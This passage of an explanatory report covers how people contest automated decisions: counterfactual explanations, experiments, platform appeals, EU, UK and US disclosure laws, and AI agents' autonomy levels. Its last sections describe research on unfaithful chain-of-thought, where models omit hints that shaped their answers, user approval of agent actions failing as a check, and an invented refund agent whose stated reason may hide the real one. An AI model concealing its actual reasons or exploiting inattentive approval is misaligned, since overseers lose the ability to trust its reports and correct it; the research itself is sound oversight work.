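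She will therefore discover the error only if she gets a counterfactual that exposes it, and which one she gets may depend on whether a programmer measured income in thousands. Huang and Grote give a similar example. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its outdated record shows debts that are too high for her income. She could spot the error if the bank told her the debt-to-income ratio she needed, but such errors are more or less random, so no method of choosing counterfactuals can reliably pick the one that reveals them. Huang and Grote argue that it would be easier and better for the bank to check the record with her directly.

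They say that this guarantees finding any error in the data. That is too optimistic, because people may not be able to check old records. Robodebt recipients, for example, had trouble confirming what they had earned five years earlier. But the approach costs the bank very little and needs no explanation method.

### What would show that a decision was wrong

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) prove a more general limit in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Suppose a counterfactual shows that the applicant would have been approved with €100 more income. She may think that such a small difference should not change the answer. If she is right, one of the two decisions is wrong, but it could be the hypothetical approval rather than her actual refusal.

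The same problem affects LIME, which makes many small changes to a loan applicant's data, records the model's results and fits a simple formula to them. If LIME shows that asking for a larger loan would have improved her chances, something is probably wrong with the model's predictions for people like her, but the decision to refuse her may still be right. Anchors, a method that finds conditions under which the result almost always stays the same, also has this limit. Most models make errors somewhere, so learning of one gives a lender little reason to reverse a particular decision.

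Freiesleben and colleagues propose three kinds of evidence that should make a lender reconsider a decision by its own standards. The simplest is evidence of an error in the applicant's record. If she proves that she missed only two payments, fewer than her record shows, and the model approves her with the corrected number, the lender can maintain its refusal only by doubting its own model. She should therefore be able to see her data and test corrected values.

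Another kind of evidence comes from equally good models that give different results. Some choices in training a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the process. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that fit past borrowers equally well, and 70 produce a refusal for the applicant while 30 produce an approval. If she should have been approved under the lender's own rule for acceptable risk, 70 models are wrong about her, and if not, 30 are. Either way at least 30 are wrong, so the lender can hardly present the refusal as the only result the data support. If 99 had produced a refusal, her case would be much weaker. This evidence is available only for learned models, and the proof assumes that her data are correct.

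The remaining kind is information the model does not use. If a program flags a student for cheating, for example, she might show her professor earlier drafts. The loan applicant's hospital stay would be another example.

A counterfactual alone can be strong evidence in one situation. If changing only a person's race would have changed the result, she has good grounds to demand a review, whatever the model's overall accuracy. But testing each characteristic separately can miss discrimination. Huang and Grote's example implies that a model might reject a black woman, and would still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but would accept her if she were a white man. Testing every combination of changes takes three tests for two characteristics and 1,023 for ten.

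The characteristic is not always obvious either. Kyle Behm, an American job applicant with bipolar disorder, was at the centre of a discrimination case about personality tests that employers' software used to reject applicants. A counterfactual could have shown that he was rejected because of his test result, but not that his illness had lowered the result or was irrelevant to the work.

Huang and Grote therefore want people to be able to ask the model several questions of their own, with help from a caseworker who knows the system, the law and earlier cases. They would limit the number of questions, because someone with enough answers could reconstruct the model or infer private data. Their proposal would bring back much of the human labour that automation was meant to save, and they leave open how much of that labour is acceptable.

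### Justifying a decision

Górski thinks the search for better technical explanations is mostly misdirected, at least for consumers. He calls the result a "regulatory fiction", in which a company formally complies but the customer learns nothing she can use. When researchers showed lawyers texts in which software had highlighted the passages that most influenced a classification, the lawyers, who were used to facts, evidence and arguments, were unsure what to make of them.

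Górski wants the lender to justify its decision, and he sees no use in giving borrowers a list of weights instead. A justification would set out the facts of the case, the relevant law and contract terms, and an argument that leads from them to the refusal. He compares the lender to a court that relies on an expert. The court may almost always follow the expert's opinion, but it cannot give "an expert decided" as its whole reason.

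This would be an improvement for the applicant with the false record, because the lender would have to state that she missed three payments. But it would be a less reliable guide to what the model did. An employee could write a sound legal argument for refusing her when the model had responded to her postcode. Someone still has to check the justification against the model, and the technical methods remain useful for that.

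Legal and technical researchers have had trouble combining their work. Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues (2024), in *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?*, concluded that different areas of European law need explanations with different properties, and that existing methods fall short, especially in being correct and in showing how certain they are. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), a 2026 systematic review by Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber found that most of the literature meant to connect law and explainable AI fails to do so. State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025), in *The explanation dialogues*, asked legal experts what they expected of explanations, and one issue they identified was whether people can contest the explanation itself. A right to do so seems sensible when different methods can give different explanations for the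 same refusal.

### Experiments with explanations

Most experiments test whether an explanation helps someone who receives a computer's advice, such as a doctor or a loan officer. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The model's predictions were the same for everyone, but only some participants could see how it worked. Those who saw a clear model with few inputs were better at predicting its output. However, people who saw a clear model were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information to take in.

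Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested whether an AI's explanations improve people's decisions, using two sets of product reviews and a set of law school admission questions. The AI was about as accurate as the participants, and each condition had roughly 100 people. People did better with the AI's help, but adding explanations did not improve their results further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether it was right or wrong. Similarly, Vaccaro and colleagues' analysis of 106 experiments found that explanations made no significant difference on average.

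A newer experiment tested explanations written in fluent prose. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes studies by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes when it explained its answer, and 37.5% when they saw only its estimate of how likely it was to be right. In a revised version of the paper, however, the differences among the four kinds of support just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). The researchers dropped their original title, *The Persuasion Paradox*, and concluded that no single kind of support always works.

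The type of explanation may matter more than whether there is one. Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, cite research in which physicians' performance was 55% when they were given explanations of a model in general and 81% to 87% when they were given explanations of the particular case. Margondai and Mouloua suggest that people disengage when an explanation contains more than they can hold in mind, especially when they are already tired. So far they have tested this theory only in computer simulations.

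Research on the people affected by decisions has mostly measured their attitudes. Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen (2023) gave people scenarios about a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. An explanation of the decision increased their trust more than knowing that the algorithm was open to inspection, but the effects were not consistent across the two scenarios. In research at University College Dublin, an explanation of how the AI worked increased trust in AI-assisted court rulings and made people less inclined to appeal unfavourable ones, according to the ResponseSource press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*.

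A court might welcome fewer appeals, but they are only good news if the people who give up had nothing to correct. Suppose that a lender wrongly refuses 100 people and rightly refuses 900, and that every appeal against a wrong refusal succeeds:

| What people receive | Wrongly refused people who appeal | Rightly refused people who appeal | Mistakes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 20 of 100 | 180 of 900 | 20 |
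| A reassuring explanation | 10 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 10 |
| An explanation that includes their data | 60 of 100 | 45 of 900 | 60 |

Both explanations reduce the number of appeals by about half, and both might do well in a survey about trust, but only the version with the data helps people affected by a mistake. To distinguish them, researchers would have to plant errors in some of the decisions and see who finds them, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did with apartment prices. Their participants were judging someone else's data, though. An applicant knows things about her life that no loan officer does, so she may be better at finding errors in her record, though she may be worse at finding errors in the model.

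### Appeals against online platforms

*Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) describes explanation as one of six steps in an idealised challenge to an AI decision. The person also has to learn of the decision, judge whether it is worth challenging, make an argument, hear the reply and get a ruling. When an online platform in the EU removes a post, its statement of reasons must say why and refer to the law or the platform's own rule, according to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*. Users are better placed than loan applicants to assess such an explanation, since they normally know what they posted and can compare it with the rule.

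In December 2025, a Czech photographer went to Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions free of charge, after Facebook removed an artistic nude. The nipples in the picture were blurred, as Meta's rules required. The centre disagreed with the removal, and Meta restored the picture in March 2026.

Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* covers April 2025 to March 2026. In that year the centre received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible, and made 10,285 decisions. It was able to review the content in only 2,907 of them:

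| Dispute | Decisions after review | Share against the platform |
|---|---|---|
| The platform removed content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform left up content that someone had reported | More than 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |
| All disputes | 2,907 | 59% |

In the other 7,378 cases the platform did not supply the content, and the centre decided for the user by default. Adding these to the 1,714 decisions it overturned after review would give users a success rate of 88%, but a default decision is not evidence that the platform was wrong. Most of the default decisions concerned suspended accounts. Platforms sometimes told the centre that they could not find the post that had led to the suspension, or sent only the user's profile text. Explaining the software would have helped these users little, because nobody could show them or the reviewer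 what they had allegedly posted.

The centre's rulings are also not binding, and they took 65 days on average. Platforms do not consistently report whether they have carried out the rulings, so it is unclear how many of the 1,714 decisions the centre disagreed with were reversed.

The 59% is not the platforms' error rate either, because people who believe a platform has treated them wrongly are more likely to appeal than people who know they broke the rules. Suppose a platform removes a million posts and is wrong about 2% of them. If 1% of the 20,000 wronged users appeal, and only 0.01% of the other 980,000, the centre will receive 200 justified appeals and 98 unjustified ones. It will overturn 67% of the removals it reviews, although only 2% of all removals were wrong.

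Other kinds of selection make the real error rate even harder to infer. Users have to know that the centre exists, fill in a form in one of seven languages and be willing to wait two months for an answer that the platform may ignore. Organised user groups helped to make March 2026 the busiest month. The platforms also influence the sample, because the centre can usually review only the material they send. About 2,000 eligible disputes in the year concerned removed posts, whereas the eight largest social media platforms reported 630 million restrictions in six months of 2025. The centre's figures show that many of the people who appealed had a good case, but they don't measure how many others had one and did not appeal.

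## What does the law require organisations to disclose about automated decisions?

A lender that refuses an applicant may owe her an explanation, a general notice or nothing, depending on where she lives and how it made the decision. Some laws apply only if no person took part in the decision. Others also apply when software advised the person who decided, and a few cover any refusal, whether a person or software made it. Most systems formally only make recommendations, so when a law applies can matter more than how much it requires organisations to disclose.

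### Decisions made solely by computer

As early as 1978, France's data protection law gave people a right to know and challenge the reasoning behind automated results that an organisation used against them. The law also barred courts from using an automated profile of someone's personality as a basis for judging their behaviour. Public agencies and private companies could use such a profile, as long as it was not their only basis.

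The EU adopted the "only basis" version, first in a 1995 directive and then in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union read this right as a general ban that applies even if the person affected never invokes it.

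The ban has three exceptions. An organisation may automate a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

The organisation also has to tell people that it makes such decisions, explain the likely consequences, and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved". Articles 13 and 14 require this without people having to ask, and Article 15(1)(h) lets them request the information later. The invented lender would have to give this information to an applicant whom its software refused automatically, but not to one whom an officer refused after reading her file.

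### A credit score as a decision

The SCHUFA case began when a lender refused a loan to OQ, a woman in Germany, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a private credit agency. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its clients made the actual credit decisions.

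On that view, nobody had to tell OQ how SCHUFA had calculated her score, because SCHUFA had made no decision and the lender that did make one lacked the formula. The Court of Justice of the European Union closed this gap by ruling that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was below the required level.

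SCHUFA therefore needed one of the three exceptions to produce such scores lawfully, and it had to tell people like OQ about the logic behind their scores. The German court seriously doubted whether national law provided an exception, because that law regulated the use of scores but not their production.

The judgment gives no percentage for "strongly". Suppose that 1,000 people with low scores apply to each of two banks. If one bank refuses 980 of them, it clearly draws strongly on the score, while a bank that refuses 600 probably doesn't, even though the score may be the reason many of those 600 were refused. Both banks may buy the same score from the same agency, so the agency's duties depend partly on how its clients use the score.

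### Is there a right to an explanation?

Researchers had argued since 2016 about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman wrote that year that it would create one. In 2017, Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that it did not.

They based their case on the law's wording. Article 22 lists human involvement, a chance to give one's view and a chance to contest the decision, but not an explanation. An explanation is mentioned only in recital 71, part of the preamble, which can guide judges but is not binding by itself. They also read "envisaged consequences" in Article 15 as referring to the future, which would require a lender to explain how its system generally worked but not why it had refused a particular applicant.

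Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that information is meaningful only if the person can use it, for example to contest the decision. *The Right to Explanation* (2025), a legal article that shares its title with Vredenburgh's paper, still described the existence of a true right to explanation under the GDPR as contested.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled what organisations must disclose about automated decisions under EU law. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had weighted certain data about her equally. The information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, so it hardly explained the refusal.

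The Court reasoned, much as Selbst and Powles had, that people cannot effectively contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it. Article 15(1)(h) therefore gives them "a genuine right to an explanation". The organisation must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Because the explanation must cover what was actually done, the agency in CK's case now has to account for the difference between the good result it reported to her and the bad one that led to the refusal.

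An expert for the Vienna court had proposed giving CK her data, the formula, the value she received for each factor and the ranges within which that value stayed the same. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that handing over a complex formula, or describing every step of the calculation, would not be concise and intelligible enough. It also ruled that a company could not excuse itself by arguing that its model was too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her data had been different, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

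A counterfactual about income would not help the invented lender's applicant discover that her record wrongly shows a third missed payment. But the Court pointed out that people can check their data under a separate part of Article 15, the general right of access. That right covers personal data whether or not a decision was "solely" automated, so the applicant could still get the information most likely to reveal the error.

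The expert had also wanted the agency to supply a year's worth of other scores from the same calculation, so that CK could check what it told her. That would have raised privacy and trade secrecy problems. Under the ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was involved. SCHUFA's answer to OQ would no longer be enough by itself, but a regulator could still decide that someone in her position may not see the exact weights.

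### Laws that also cover advice

The EU's AI Act extends the right to explanation to decisions that people make with software. According to *Article 86*, part of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, the right covers decisions that an organisation takes "on the basis of the output" of certain high-risk AI systems. If such a decision significantly affects a person in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

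The relevant systems are listed in Annex III, which includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that systems that assess people's creditworthiness also count as high-risk. If an officer at the invented lender had used such a system, the applicant could ask how much the score had influenced the officer, which the GDPR's rules on automated decisions would not let her do.

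Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, describes the laws as complementary and says "meaningful" should have the same sense in both. BEUC also asks for guidelines under which organisations would explain decisions without waiting for a request, and would promptly give reasons if they refused to explain one. Article 86 contains no deadline. BEUC summarises the right as covering decisions based "mainly" on an AI system's output, but the article does not include that word, which would narrow the right.

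The AI Act is also narrower than the GDPR because its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people, whereas the GDPR has no such exclusion. A system like Michigan's MiDAS would therefore probably fall outside Article 86, even though MiDAS decided many cases without human input.

It is also unclear when the right begins. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026, and Holistic AI's *Article 113*, a copy of the amended timetable, gives no later date for Article 86. But the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027. A bank could argue that it has no high-risk system to explain before then. An applicant could answer that Article 86 refers to systems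 listed in Annex III, which already exists. The bank's argument seems somewhat stronger, since the postponed rules also determine which listed systems are not high-risk, but the amended text does not settle the question.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains that the delay also covers the obligations of organisations that use these systems. These include a duty to tell people that a high-risk system helps make decisions about them. Even if the right to an explanation already applies, many people may not know before December 2027 that they have anything to ask about.

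Borrowers in the EU have clearer rights under the new Consumer Credit Directive, which has applied since 20 November 2026. It covers most consumer loans of up to €100,000, but not mortgages. If a lender's creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask a person at the lender to explain the assessment, including its logic and risks. She can also give her own view and request a review. If the lender refuses her the loan, it must tell her that it used automated processing. These rights apply even if an officer made the final decision.

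Australia's new rule covers a wide range of decisions but requires organisations to disclose little about each one. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act must state in their privacy policies if a computer program uses personal information to make decisions that could significantly affect people. The duty also applies if the program does something "substantially and directly related" to making the decision. The policy must list the kinds of information and decisions involved, but the rule doesn't require organisations to explain individual decisions to the people affected. Someone who received a Robodebt notice might have learned from such a policy that the department compared income records by computer, but not that it had divided their yearly wages by 26.

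The US state of Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law before it took effect. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the official summary of SB 26-189, the new act applies to technology that "materially influences" decisions such as those about jobs, loans, housing and public benefits. Organisations must notify people who interact with such technology and, within 30 days of an adverse decision, describe its role in plain language. People can request their data, correct factual errors and ask for meaningful human review.

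Developers and users of these systems must keep records of their compliance for at least three years. This requirement might have made some difference in Colorado's own benefits system, which kept no audit trail. But the act gives individuals no new right to sue, and until 2030 the attorney general must give an organisation 60 days to correct a violation, if it can be corrected, before taking action. The legislature also dropped the earlier law's duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The new act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, although the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

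### More automation, with safeguards

The United Kingdom inherited the GDPR's ban but has since relaxed it. Under Articles 22A to 22D of its own version, in force since February 2026, organisations may automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the EU's three exceptions. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. An organisation that automates a significant decision must tell the people affected about it, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention if they ask for it. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it.

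Whether California's privacy regulations apply also depends on how much a human contributes to the decision. From 1 January 2027, they cover technology that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making about matters such as loans, housing and employment. Businesses must give notice before using it, usually offer a way to opt out, and, on request, explain its logic and how its output affected the person asking. An earlier draft also covered software that substantially helped a human decide, but the regulator removed that provision. A separate California law, SB 947, covers discipline and dismissal at work from July 2027.

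### Reasons for any refusal

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, long before most of these laws existed. Federal rules on equal credit opportunity entitle an applicant to the specific reasons for a refusal, whether an officer, a program or both made the decision. The lender cannot just say that she failed to reach the required score. The lender in the invented example would have to mention the applicant's missed payments, and if it said how many there were, she might discover the false entry.

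Similarly, the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send a statement of reasons when they impose a restriction, even if a human moderator imposed it. The statement must disclose any use of automation in the decision.

| Law | What triggers the duty | What the organisation must disclose | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | A significant decision made solely by automated processing | The procedure and principles it actually applied | May 2018 |
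| UK Articles 22A to 22D | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision and ways to contest it | February 2026 |
| California privacy regulations | Technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making | Notice before use; logic and outcome on request | 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A significant decision based on the output of a listed high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally 2 August 2026; high-risk rules from 2 December 2027 |
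| Consumer Credit Directive | A credit assessment that involves automated processing | An explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks | 20 November 2026 |
| Australian Privacy Act | A program that makes a significant decision or contributes substantially and directly to it | Kinds of decisions and data, in a privacy policy | 10 December 2026 |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Technology that materially influences an important decision | Notice; a description of its role after an adverse result | 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit delays it |
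| US equal credit rules | Any refusal of credit | The specific reasons | 1970s |

### Can an organisation avoid the duty by adding a reviewer?

Suppose a bank has a clerk sign 400 automated refusals in a four-hour morning so that it can claim the decisions were not "solely" automated. The clerk would have 36 seconds for each refusal, which is too little time to review the file.

Under European regulators' joint guidelines on automated decisions, which the Court cited in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. California's regulations contain a similar test. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. The clerk would fail both tests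 even if the bank's written procedures gave her all the authority she needed.

Courts have also looked at how decisions are made in practice, not only at formal arrangements. In April 2023, an Amsterdam appeals court found that human involvement in some of Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers had been little more than symbolic. Human involvement was also at issue when the Dutch regulator later fined the company.

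The SCHUFA judgment points in the same direction, but its scope is less clear. In Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*, lawyers interpret it as covering banks whose staff take part but almost always follow the score. However, the case involved a score that one company produced and another used, and the Court was concerned that neither would have to explain it. That concern is weaker when a bank calculates its own scores, because the bank has the formula and also makes the decision. Such a bank could argue that its staff make the decision and that the judgment does not apply.

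Counting how often a low score leads to a refusal can also give a different answer from examining what the reviewers did. Suppose two banks each refuse 980 of 1,000 applicants with low scores. At one, a clerk signs without reading the files. At the other, officers study every file and find good reasons to depart from the score in 20 cases. The banks have the same refusal rate, but judged by what the reviewers did, only the first has automated its decisions. Refusal rates are easier to check from outside, but relying on them could treat careful officers as if they had done nothing, and it would give a bank a reason to approve a few low scorers at random.

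To apply the other test, someone needs to know how long the officers spent on each file, what they saw and whether their managers accepted overrides. The bank holds this information, and the GDPR requires it to be able to show that it complies with the law, so asserting that its reviewers are diligent is not enough. But the applicant may first have to persuade a regulator to ask for it. OQ complained in October 2018 and waited more than five years for the Court's ruling. CK's case concerned a €10 phone contract. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, but she was still trying to enforce that decision in 2025.

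If a law also requires disclosure when software only advises, an organisation gains little by adding a nominal human reviewer. But such laws also create new disputes about which decisions they cover. A Colorado employer might accept that its software ranked the candidates but deny that the ranking materially influenced whom it hired. Anyone who disputes this will again need the employer's records.

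Neither argument helps an American lender, which must give specific reasons for every refusal. However, the lender does not have to say in those reasons that a computer was involved. An applicant could learn which missed payments counted against her without learning that the officer who signed the letter had never read her file.

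## What changes when the decision maker is an AI agent?

Most laws on automated decisions assume there is one decision to explain. The invented lender's program receives an application, calculates a score and gives an answer, in the same order for everyone. An AI agent plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. Its owner sets the goal and gives it tools, such as a database or an email account, but the agent chooses the steps. One instruction can therefore lead to many decisions that nobody specified.

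### One refund request

In an invented example, an online shop tells its agent to handle refund requests fairly and according to the shop's policy. The policy allows a full refund within 30 days, and a refund after that "where appropriate". A customer writes that her €80 kettle stopped working after five weeks and asks for her money back, and the agent sends her €40.

| Step | What the agent decides | What record it leaves |
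|---|---|---|
| 1 | To treat the message as a late return, not a report of a faulty product | None, unless its written reasoning mentions this |
| 2 | To look up her earlier refunds as well as this order | A database query in the log |
| 3 | Not to ask for a photograph of the kettle | None |
| 4 | To count her three earlier refunds against her | None, unless its written reasoning mentions this |
| 5 | To refund half the price | A payment of €40 |
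| 6 | To tell her that the 30-day period has passed | The email |
| 7 | To close the case without involving staff | A status of "resolved" |

Someone at the lender chose to deduct five points for a missed payment and could defend that choice, but no one at the shop decided that earlier refunds should count against a customer with a broken kettle. The log shows that the agent looked up those refunds, but not whether they changed the amount. The email gives a true reason but may leave out the one that determined the amount.

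Errors can also accumulate. If each of the seven steps is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, all seven are right in about 87% of cases (0.98⁷). At least one wrong step then affects about one customer in eight.

### Five levels of autonomy

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its design lets it operate without its user. They name five levels after the user's role:

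| Level | The user's role | How the work is divided | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and directs, and the agent helps on request | Full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do part of the work | Editing the plan, or taking over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads, and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Giving feedback, pausing, requesting changes |
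| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it is stuck or needs permission for something consequential | Approving or rejecting |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Reading the log, or using an emergency off switch |

Feng and colleagues' five-level scale describes a working relationship over a whole task, while the older ten-level scale of automation describes how far a computer takes over a function. They follow a single agent, with the same model and tools, through each level as it researches the economic effects of generative AI. At level 3, it might ask the user what the report should be like. At level 4, it picks a bullet-pointed format and asks only for confirmation. At level 5, it writes the report. The agent's abilities stay the same throughout, so Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose how much autonomy to give it. Even a very capable agent has little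 autonomy if it must consult someone before every action.

Companies have started to apply the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which rates the risk of agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts it and calls for stricter controls at the higher levels. The labels can be confusing because *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes another scale, based on the AI's role, that puts "consultant" at level 2 and "collaborator" at level 3, the reverse of their order here.

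The scale also does not include a role for the person affected by the decision. Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever makes the initial request. That could be the customer with the kettle, even though only the shop's staff could approve or stop anything.

They leave open how to keep users at level 4 from approving everything without thinking. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approval is a formality, the agent's real level is higher than the company's policy says. It recommends measuring how long approvals take and how often reviewers edit or reject proposals. It also suggests testing reviewers with planted proposals that contain serious mistakes and are blocked before they take effect.

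### How often users let agents act alone

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which at the time asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it act without any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is one uninterrupted stretch of the agent's work. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, though the company acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. People who distrusted the agent may also have given up before their 750th session,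 which would raise the average even if nobody changed their habits.

An agent can also stop to ask the user for clarification. Anthropic found that on complex tasks Claude Code did this more often than users interrupted it. *SWE-chat* (2026), which analyses a separate set of real programming sessions, found the opposite. The agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted in 3.5% to 5.2%. Those users also objected to what the agent had done after roughly 46% of their prompts, so many of them were checking the results even if they had not approved the steps.

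Anthropic also sampled nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes marked a person as involved when none was. Only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible, but almost half were in software engineering, where people can usually test a change before releasing it. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, and the refund agent sends one in every case.

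Later figures cast doubt on user approval as a safeguard. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of the agent's permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so Anthropic also tested whether people would refuse a dangerous one. It had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, and in August 2026 Anthropic began making this check the default for most subscribers, in place of user approval.

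The experiment supported a product change the company wanted to make, and the testers were not risking their own code. Still, the result fits what earlier research on automation bias would predict for people who answer the same question dozens of times.

Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, a much higher share than for commands. Plans may just be easier to disagree with. But the difference suggests that the shop's staff would do better to review how the agent intends to treat late claims than to approve 200 payments one by one. They might then notice that it counts earlier refunds, though they would not find out that this particular customer's kettle was broken.

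### What developers disclose

A shop would probably buy most of its agent from somebody else. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents from public information and correspondence with their developers. Thirteen were platforms on which businesses build agents for their own work. Staff usually keep close control while designing such an agent (autonomy levels 1 to 2), but once deployed it often runs at levels 3 to 5, and an incoming email can trigger it.

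The Index looked for eight kinds of information about safety and testing for each of 30 agents, 240 items in all, and found nothing public for 135 of them. Only four agents had a safety report about the agent itself. The others had at most a report on the underlying model, which cannot show how the model behaves once it has tools, memory and permission to act. The Index found no information about testing by outsiders for 23 agents.

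Other gaps would affect the shop and its customers more directly. Ten agents gave users a detailed record of their actions along with the model's written reasoning, and six gave only a summary of the reasoning. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether a customer could inspect individual runs. Twenty-one agents had no documented practice of telling people by default that they were dealing with AI. The business platforms generally leave this disclosure to the company that uses the agent.

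A developer may have done work that an empty field in the Index doesn't show, because Staufer and colleagues did not test the agents and only four developers sent substantive comments. But a shop choosing a supplier has to rely on much the same public information. The Index also describes a problem that better disclosure by one company would not solve. The platform's developer cannot anticipate every use, and the business cannot examine the model, so each lacks information about the other's part in what the agent does.

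### Is an agent's written reasoning an explanation?

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act. The refund agent might write that the claim came after 30 days and that half the price would be a fair compromise. The model generates this text in the same way as the rest of its output, even though it reads like an employee's explanation. The text explains the €40 payment only if the reasons in it led to that payment. Researchers call reasoning that meets this condition faithful.

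In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1's 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

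Both models are now old, and the hints were artificial. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for the problem without planting hints. They asked models, for example, whether one thing was bigger than another, and separately whether the second was bigger than the first. Sometimes a model answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. This happened with 13% of question pairs for GPT-4o-mini, but with well under 1% for the best reasoning models. The evaluation organisation METR found the same year that when a hint took several steps to use, the written reasoning nearly always revealed it. Written reasoning is therefore a better guide to long calculations than to simple influences, which can affect a model's answer without appearing in the text.

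The customer's three earlier refunds are a simple influence, so the shop could test for it by running her request 100 times with her refund history and 100 times without it. If the agent offered half the price in 70 runs with the history and 20 without it, the history affects its offers, regardless of the reasoning it gives. One run of each would not be enough, because a language model can respond differently to the same request. Even with 200 runs, the test would show only how the agent tends to treat such requests, not what happened in the run that cost her €40.

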